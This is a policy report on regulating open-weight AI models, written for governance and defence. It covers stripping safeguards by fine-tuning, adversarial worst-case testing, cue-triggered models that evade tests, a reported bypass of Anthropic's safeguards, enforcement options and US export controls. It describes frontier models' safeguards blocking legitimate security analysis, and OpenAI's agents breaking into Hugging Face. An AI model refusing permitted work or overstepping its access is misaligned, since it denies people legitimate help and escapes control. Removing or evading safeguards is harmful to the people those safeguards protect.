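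Government evaluators had already tested K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a different hacking test, and outperformed the open-weight model that had led in June. TechInformed reported that the evaluators also found K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot published the weights afterwards. Outside testing before an open release is therefore practical, although testers need the weights or equivalent access to try everything a modifier could.

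### Testing the worst case before release

In worst-case testing, the developer assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures how dangerous the model would then be. It decides what kind of attacker to plan for, modifies the model as that attacker would, and tests the modified model for a few severe dangers. It then compares the scores with a fixed limit and with those of models already available.

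OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as a hostile user might. It assumed that an attacker with $1 million or more to spend on computing still couldn't train a similar model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues made one version that almost never refused a dangerous request and was otherwise about as capable as the original. They gave other versions extra training in biology or hacking, along with suitable tools.

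Unlike the biology training, the hacking training achieved very little. The original model hadn't refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. In simulated computer networks, no version completed an attack without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on someone else's live system.

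OpenAI's limit was its "high" capability level, which for biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that level even after the hostile fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues had easily removed gpt-oss's refusals, so their conclusion depended on how capable the model was. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "high" level, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing models safely. They also acknowledged that a better-equipped attacker might do more than they had, for example by collecting more specialised data or restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

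### Could a law require these methods?

Worst-case testing is ready to become a legal duty for the few companies that publish very capable models, because OpenAI has shown that a developer can do it. A law could name the dangers to test for, specify the attacker's budget and skills, and require the developer to give the regulator its results before publishing the weights. Few smaller developers could spend $1 million attacking their own models, so they could share a government testing service.

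A pass mark would be harder to justify. The tests mostly use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and some of OpenAI's scores had margins of error of several percentage points. A failed test is also much more informative than a pass. If a modified model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the regulator knows that an attacker could achieve at least that much. But a model may pass only because the testers were less skilled or less patient than a future attacker.

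The developer also has an incentive not to test thoroughly, so independent testers should repeat at least part of the work. The regulator should leave a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

The evidence supports requiring developers to explain how they filter their data. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier companies mentioned filtering but did not say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or whether it worked. A rule that only required filtering would be too easy to satisfy. Moonshot could have complied with it and still published a model that solved 81% of its hacking tasks. It would make more sense to limit what a model can do after hostile modification and let developers choose how to meet that limit.

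Tamper-resistant training can't yet support a legal standard. A regulator could require a model to withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, for example, but the only models known to have done so were small, and their resistance came from filtering the training data. A company shouldn't get permission to publish a dangerous model just because it has trained the model not to output the dangerous knowledge it still contains.

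### What modifiers need to know

Most modifiers mean no harm, and the original developer can make accidents much easier to avoid. The clinic needs to know exactly which version of the model it has, how often the original model refused dangerous requests in testing, how to repeat the test, and what kinds of fine-tuning have weakened the safeguards before. Williams and colleagues recommend that original developers provide this sort of information and warn modifiers whose changes seem to have raised the risk.

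The usual place for such information is a model card, a document that accompanies a model on a hosting site. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had some safety information, but the second count relied on keywords, so a passing mention of security could qualify. More popular models didn't have noticeably better safety documentation.

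Many of the safety sections were too vague to use. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" gives the clinic no way to check whether its own version is worse. Chae and colleagues want a separate safety card that describes how the developer tested the model, what went wrong, and under what conditions the safeguards failed. The card would also name any other models that supplied training data or feedback. A modifier could then tell whether a model's behavior came from another company's system, as Alpaca's did from OpenAI's.

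Fully disclosing how to break a model's safeguards would help people who wanted to break them. OpenAI dealt with this by describing its hostile fine-tuning only in outline and keeping the modified weights private. A law could similarly require test questions and refusal rates on the public card but restrict the details of successful attacks to the regulator and vetted researchers.

Documentation can also state what the original developer forbids, but these rules may have little legal force. Only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy. More than 60% used permissive copyright licences, such as Apache 2.0, which let people use and modify the model for almost any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy against harmful uses conflicts with these terms and may be unenforceable. They add that copyright may not protect model weights at all, since it generally requires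 a human author. A government that wants to stop people from removing safeguards will probably have to prohibit the practice itself rather than rely on the developer's terms.

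## Enforcing rules on fine-tuning once weights are public

A law against removing a model's safeguards can be enforced only if someone can detect violations and act on them. The original developer can rarely do either once it has published the weights. The other candidates are cloud providers, companies that sell fine-tuning, sites that host models, app stores, and whoever has a copy of the weights.

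The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the US debate concentrates too much on chips and too little on cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring, where AI systems interact with the world. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. This is persuasive for people who need such a firm to modify a model, but many don't.

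### How small the job is

Suppose a company fine-tunes the example model on a billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, somewhat less than half its peak, the job takes:

(1.2 × 10^21) / (4 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 830 GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so eight rented chips would finish in a little over four days. At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several US bills, would take about 69 million GPU-hours. Removing the model's refusals with ten examples would take one chip about 15 seconds, probably less time than loading the model.

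### Cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who is paying, which chips they have rented and for how long. It doesn't normally look at what the customer is computing, and many businesses would leave if it did. Eight chips running for four days could be fine-tuning a model or running a customer service chatbot.

A law could require cloud providers to check customers' identities, keep records, report very large jobs and cut off customers when a court orders it. The shelved US export rule of January 2025 was a small step towards this. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), guidance issued with the rule described it as a warning sign for US cloud companies when a foreign company's US subsidiary has an advanced model trained and then receives the weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that fine-tuning counted towards the rule's threshold of 10^26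 operations. But the rule exempted published weights, and 830 GPU-hours of fine-tuning would have added almost nothing to the count.

If a government lowered the reporting threshold to cover the billion-token job, cloud providers would have to report every job of that size, including those that had nothing to do with fine-tuning. A provider with 100,000 H100s in constant use could run about a million such jobs a year. The ten-example job would still be far below the threshold.

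MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these. This is partly true of the largest models, because few people own a machine that can run them. At two bytes each, 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of five H100s, and fine-tuning usually needs more. But a model with 7 billion weights takes up only 14 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming computer, and someone with enough money can rent chips abroad to fine-tune a model.

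Cloud providers are therefore more useful for investigating illegal fine-tuning than for detecting it. Once the police have a suspect, billing records can show what that person rented and when.

### Companies that sell fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can see much more of what its customers are doing than a cloud provider can. The customer hands over the training data, the company runs the training, and the finished model often stays on the company's servers. A law could require the company to search the data for obvious dangers, test how often the model refuses dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning, keep the results, and suspend customers who remove safeguards.

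Testing the finished model is probably more valuable than searching the data, because even harmless-looking data, such as lists of numbers, can make a model misaligned. Testing also finds unintended changes. If the clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own letters had used such a service, it might have learned before anyone used the model that the refusal rate had fallen from 98% to 90%.

The test is cheap enough to run on every job. Getting 1,000 answers from the example model takes about 500 seconds on one chip at the speed assumed above. Chips are usually much less efficient at generating text than at training, but even if the test took ten times as long, it would cost less than $3 at $2 an hour.

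A determined customer can evade rules enforced through companies that offer fine-tuning. They can train a model to behave well until it sees a particular cue, which a standard test would probably miss. If a company refuses the job, they can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves. If the company hands over the finished weights, it can't see what the customer does to them next.

### Sites that host models

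A hosting site has the model file, the uploader's account, the description and the number of downloads. Uploaders often also name the original model, but an uploader with something to hide can leave the name out.

The main difficulty is the number of models. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. In August 2026, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, put the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone at more than 200,000. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take officials more than 33,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 20 people.

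Automatic testing is more realistic. Running the $3 test on 200,000 models would cost roughly $560,000, even if every one were as large as the example model, and most are much smaller. A law could therefore require large sites to test popular language models and publish the results, as well as remove illegal models when someone reports them. Careful businesses could use the published results to avoid a model that refuses only 3% of dangerous requests, but criminals could use the same results to find it.

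A rule for hosting sites wouldn't cover private sharing or sites in countries that ignored it. People who modify a model can also publish their method, either with the model, as the Alpaca team did, or without it. Ten training examples fit on a page, so someone could post them on any forum.

### App stores

An app store can identify an app's publisher, read the app's description and test the app, but it has much less control over the model behind it. That model often runs on a remote server, and the publisher can replace it without submitting a new version of the app. A law could require stores to reject apps with a banned purpose and to make publishers name the model they use, but stores would mostly have to trust publishers to name the right one.

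There is little direct evidence on how well this would work for AI. *Banning What Beats Us*, a personal commentary by polispandit, cites the US ban on TikTok, which app stores obeyed only briefly before a presidential memo suspended it. App stores can evidently remove even a very popular product quickly if the government insists. That would help against a "nudifier" advertised to teenagers, but a nudifier can also operate through a website, and someone running a model on their own computer doesn't need an app store.

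### The person who holds the weights

Nobody is watching when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model at home, so the police will rarely hear of it.

A search of the computer may not identify an illegal model. Britain has given its border officers the power to make travellers unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying child sexual abuse material. A scan then compares the files with a database of known images in about 15 seconds. Officers could search for known illegal models in the same way, but any further fine-tuning would change the file and prevent an exact match.

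A law can still make it a crime to have or make certain models, so that the police can act when they find one. Such a crime is hard to define without also covering thousands of people who modify models harmlessly.

### Britain's offence of making an abuse-image generator

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, outlaws AI models made to generate images of child sexual abuse. Making, possessing or distributing such images was already illegal in the UK, but according to the government's factsheet on the Act, the fine-tuned models that produced them were not. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material, found an anonymous web page with links to models that could imitate 128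 named victims.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty.

The Act has several defences and exemptions:

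- People accused of possessing or supplying a generator can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect it.
- Someone who received one without asking for it has a defence to possession if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A hosting site is not liable for a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removed it on finding out.
- People investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can handle generators for their work.

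The government can also authorise organisations to possess generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. Without this permission, people trying to prevent the crime could commit it by possessing a generator.

The offence seems not to have taken effect yet. On 25 August 2026, the official text of the section that creates it, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still marked as not in force. A government minister chooses when most provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* start. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists offences on intimate images and "image generators" among the changes already in force, but doesn't specify whether these include the child abuse offence. The term "image generators" may instead refer to the Act's separate offences on nudification tools, which are covered by the Home Office's police guidance *Making or supplying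 purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October.

### Why a narrow offence avoids a general licence

A licensing authority has to decide in advance which modifications are acceptable, so even people who have done nothing wrong must apply. The British offence places no requirements on the clinic or the student who teaches a model to write recipes. Like the EU's ban on nudifiers, it depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning, whether that took 15 seconds or 830 GPU-hours. The images are already illegal, so officials don't have to weigh the model's benefits against its harms.

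The offence also does not apply to a model's original developer. The government's factsheet states that it "will not criminalise AI developers", only offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. A company could therefore publish an image model without committing the offence, even if the model was very easy to adapt for this purpose. Any duty to make models harder to adapt would have to come from another law.

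It is too early to know whether the offence will reduce the supply of abuse images. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, although making them was already a crime. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The offence should at least let the police charge someone who sells models but has no abuse images on their computer.

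The same approach is harder to apply to hacking or biology, where legitimate and criminal users want similar abilities. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes Hugging Face's response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face wanted to use frontier models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

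A law against possessing a model that helps with hacking would have made Hugging Face a suspect. Lawmakers could instead ban adapting or supplying a model with intent to help someone commit a computer crime. That would protect security researchers, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, and someone who published a modified model "for research" would be hard to convict.

### What export controls can reach

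If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a government can control access through the developer. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide after the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use them. Nobody can switch off published weights in this way. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have so far escaped US export licensing because they cannot be contained. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints".

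Before a model's weights are published, an export control could block their release. The developer would have to check who each recipient was. Just Security argues that this requirement would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. Once the weights are public, a government can no longer control them, but it can still restrict chips, rented computing, technical help and dealings with the original developer.

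In July 2026, US officials threatened to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US technology. They accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Listing Moonshot might slow its next model or discourage it from publishing one, but it would not remove Kimi K3 from computers that already have it or stop anyone from fine-tuning it.

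### What a national ban can reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. A government can at least ban its own companies from hosting or using a model. Lawfare reported in September 2026 that the US was considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions.

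MacCarthy opposes a ban on all open-weight models but wants one on dangerous models that have failed a safety assessment. The usual objection is that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse images, which some people obtain anyway, and that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies as anything else sold on the dark web.

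The comparison with abuse images is better than the one with guns, because images, like model weights, are files that anyone can copy. It shows that a ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. But a ban's value depends on the type of harm. Fraud and fake nude images increase with the number of people using a model, so cutting the number of users by 90% would prevent a lot of harm. A biological attack might need only one user, and the people most committed to an attack are the least likely to obey a ban.

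A broad ban would also harm security. Uren opposes an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models partly because Hugging Face found one very useful. A ban limited to models that had failed an assessment would do less harm, but a model could fail because it was good at hacking, and the same skill makes it useful to defenders.

### Modifiers and hosts in other countries

If someone in one country modifies a model and uploads it to a site in a second, and someone in a third downloads it, each government can usually act only against the person or company within its reach. The British offence extends this reach somewhat by covering British nationals and UK companies that act abroad, so a British citizen who made an abuse-image generator in Spain could be prosecuted at home. A foreigner who did the same would be a matter for the Spanish police, although anyone in Britain who knowingly downloaded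 the model would commit the possession offence.

MacCarthy accepts that the main enforcement gap is offshore computing and companies outside US jurisdiction, and proposes closing it through international cooperation, especially with China. The US and China already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. MacCarthy thinks that they could also cooperate on clear, narrow and technical AI risks, and that the US would have more leverage if it required every model on the US market to meet US safety rules.

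China's position matters because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Uren cites reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on them. In a July speech, however, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source as well as keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance these goals. Requiring approval before powerful weights left the country could prevent far more than a US ban imposed after publication. But other countries would be relying on Chinese officials to decide what was too dangerous, and those officials might care more about political control or commercial advantage than about safety.

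### Careless firms and determined individuals

Rules on fine-tuning have a good chance of restraining careless firms. A clinic that fine-tunes a model, for example, has an address, a reputation and money to lose, and it probably buys its computing from a well-known company. Regulators already have some authority over such firms. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law applies to personal data used in fine-tuning, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for makers of digital products.

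Requiring such a firm to test its model's refusals before release would add little to its costs. Suppose the test costs $3 in computing and $200 in staff time, and the fine for skipping it is $50,000. The firm would save money by running the test if its chance of getting caught were above:

203 / 50,000 ≈ 0.4%

A regulator could enforce testing with occasional inspections, especially if fine-tuning services ran the test automatically and hosting sites asked for the result. Most careless firms would probably comply without threats once they had the test.

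Someone who wants a model without safeguards can comply only by giving up the project. If they work on their own computer and publish nothing, they have almost no chance of being caught, so a larger fine would make little difference. Registration, compute reporting and mandatory testing are nearly useless against such a person.

People who sell or publish illegal models are easier to catch because they need customers and so must advertise. Offences based on purpose, quick removal of models by hosting sites, and payment and cloud records could all help to stop them. These measures could also make illegal models harder for casual users to find. But they would do little to stop a skilled person working in private. If one such person could use a model to cause a catastrophe, the government has to act before the original developer publishes the weights.

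## The United States in 2026: export licences, voluntary review and constitutional limits

In June 2026, the US government began deciding when the public could use some of the most capable American models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. It relied on a review that it calls voluntary and on a power designed to control exports. Both applied only to closed models and not to open-weight models, where early action matters most.

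### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded by signing an executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The test measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count unless it was also good at hacking.

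Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, who would get early access partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

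The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only how officials can interpret that section, so it doesn't affect the powers Congress had already given them. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### An export licence for Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off the models for everyone.

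Another US company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies the company as Amazon and reports that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

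Exporters normally consult public rules to find out whether they need a licence for a particular item, destination and buyer. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations, the Commerce Department can also tell a company by private letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that certain transactions need a licence. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and the department doesn't have to publish it.

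The letter to Anthropic cited two grounds. One was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but it identifies several ways in which the letter went beyond earlier practice:

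- It seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the rescinded export rule of 2025 had covered only weights. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't specify one.
- It treated use of a model through an API as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
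- It turned a regulation about intelligence services in particular countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

The claim about APIs is probably the most important. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have this power.

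### Release on the government's terms

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

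On the same day, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman wrote that the process wasn't "optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The department withdrew its remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or circumstances changed. The commitments therefore worked much like licence conditions, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence. OpenAI got what Axios called a "green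 light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and described it to selected companies on 4 August. The White House still hadn't published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so its terms are known only from news reports.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This is sensible because test results apply only to the version tested.

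The White House AI guidelines exempted US companies' open-weight models from government review, the Wall Street Journal reported (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Only the makers of closed US models were expected to submit them, so Chinese open-weight models were also left out. The exemption may not last, because officials told companies that they were considering adding open models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

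Suppose the developer of the example model has made it very good at hacking. The government expects up to 30 days of review if the developer sells access through its own servers, but the framework sets no expectations if the developer publishes the weights.

According to Ramkumar, the administration wanted to make AI safe without slowing innovation. One could also argue for exempting weak models, whether open or closed, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and reviewing weaker American ones would achieve little. But that argument doesn't justify exempting an American open-weight model that is better at hacking than anything already available, and the reported exemption would cover such a model.

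### Is this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The centre is a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration on many issues. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the government now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

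Some critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards once most of an industry takes part.

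The government says developers can choose whether to take part. The June order supports this, and a company that declined a review would not break any law. The framework also seems to affect very few companies. Ramkumar's sources expected it to involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence in the strict sense, at least for foreign users. OpenAI never did, and could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The arrangement since then most resembles a reserve power to block models, with a doubtful legal basis. For a company deciding when to launch, the threat of a block may matter as much as a licensing law would. The public gets less from this arrangement than from a licensing law, however, because officials don't have to find a model safe before its release.

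### How the system worked

The government acted quickly. Anthropic got its first exemption after 14 days and full permission after 18, and OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have given officials 90 days for a first review. But a cabinet secretary was negotiating with one company, which wouldn't be possible with hundreds of applicants, let alone thousands of modifiers. It's also hard to know how much the process improved safety. Axios reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns about its safeguards.

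Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, a restriction on foreign access also cut off every American customer. Axios reported that the suspension weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, and some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". A licensing law would need a way to restrict a dangerous use or group of users without shutting down the whole service, and developers would have to build the identity checks in advance.

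The framework's criteria were much worse than its speed. The hacking test is classified, so a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered. The framework reportedly doesn't define "state of the art" or "national security risk" clearly either. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because publishing the test questions could help developers train models to pass, but publishing the deadlines, the grounds for refusal and the names of the responsible officials would not. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that companies, researchers and allies outside the process have to guess how it works.

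As a partial remedy, Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical characteristics worry them, they could publish a control in a temporary category that already exists in the export rules. All developers would then face the same threshold.

A company also had no obvious way to appeal. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, so a judge might decide there is nothing left to rule on. A developer that wants a quick review of its next model also has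 good reason not to sue.

The episode also left room for political favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Just Security reported speculation that the Commerce Department had singled Anthropic out because of that dispute. But officials had received a specific complaint about the models' safeguards, they delayed OpenAI's launch too, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. The motive remains unclear. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or hold back a model to help a rival company in which his family had invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened, but the secrecy would make either very hard for outsiders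 to notice.

The system does almost nothing about modified models. The June order does not mention fine-tuning. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to be better at hacking is neither required nor asked to tell the NSA. The order also does not provide for a second review if a company gets its closed model approved and then sells fine-tuning to customers.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, the company could challenge a restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The Center would apply the same protections to restrictions on open-weight models.

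### What officials can do without a new law

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written about two years before these events, concluded that the government could not license frontier models under existing law, but that it had several powers that could do part of what licensing would do.

The export regulations let officials restrict the transfer of non-public software and data to foreigners, even inside the US. They generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain and pass on, so officials usually can't use them to stop the publication of open-source software. A letter ordering a developer not to publish its weights would therefore be even harder to defend than the one Anthropic received.

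This exemption may not protect every model built on public weights. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model into a hacking tool and doesn't publish the new weights, an is-informed letter might stop it from selling them abroad. If it posted them for everyone to download, the exemption would probably apply. The 2025 export rule had much the same odd result.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the government more authority. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on large training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. The Act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and services for national defence. In theory, officials could reserve advanced chips for companies that met licensing conditions. The institute considered this unlikely, because no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

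Another part of the Act protects companies from antitrust lawsuits when they make voluntary agreements that the president has approved. AI companies could use this protection to agree on common safety standards or to limit how fast they increase the size of training runs. The institute thought this could support a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime". Such a regime would at least have a statutory basis, unlike the informal request that delayed GPT-5.6.

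### Whether Congress has given enough authority

Mark and Scher argue that only Congress can create a proper approval system. They rely mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over something of great economic or political importance. The power to require permission before the country's most valuable software is released would surely be of this kind.

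The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* adds to the difficulty. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, but must now decide for themselves which interpretation is best. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026) points out that these doctrines can work against deregulation as well as regulation. A federal court in Maryland used *Loper Bright* against a Trump administration health insurance rule that probably gave people less protection than the law required. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the president's use of an emergency economic powers law to impose tariffs. The Institute for Law & AI had listed the same law among the more promising ways to oversee AI. The ruling makes ambitious uses of that law against AI companies riskier,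 though it doesn't prevent every use.

The government could defend the June letter by pointing out that Congress expressly allowed interim controls on emerging technologies and that judges often defer to the government on national security. The weakest part of its case is the claim that using a model through an API is an export. A permanent licensing system for every frontier model would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge than a brief restriction on two models, because officials would be relying on a few words about interim controls to regulate a whole industry.

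Congress could remove most of this risk by writing the power into a statute. The statute should expressly let the agency change technical thresholds as models improve, and it should state which modifications it covers. If it required licences for "frontier models" without mentioning altered copies, and the agency later decided that every fine-tuned version was also a frontier model, thousands of people would suddenly need the agency's permission. They could argue, with a good chance of success, that Congress had never decided to regulate them.

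Even with clear authority, the agency would usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before changing a threshold. Mark and Scher consider this delay the largest legal obstacle to approving models. Congress could let the agency adopt temporary thresholds immediately and require it to complete the normal procedure within, say, six months.

Mark and Scher consider procedural due process claims a smaller problem. The government must usually give people notice and a chance to respond before taking away something the law entitles them to. They recommend that a licensing law define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. If training and release require separate permission, for example, a company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and then claim a right to release the model. The law should make clear that permission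 to train doesn't guarantee permission to release.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the web page for this research, describes the analysis as a starting point and acknowledges that the topic was outside the supervising team's expertise. The advice to get authority from Congress is still fairly safe, since the Institute for Law & AI reached the same conclusion.

### Whether weights are speech

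A statute could still violate the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish and teach Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but export rules required a licence. A federal district court accepted that source code, the text that programmers write, could be protected speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that a computer runs, because object code instructs a machine and doesn't communicate with people. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and its rulings don't bind other courts.

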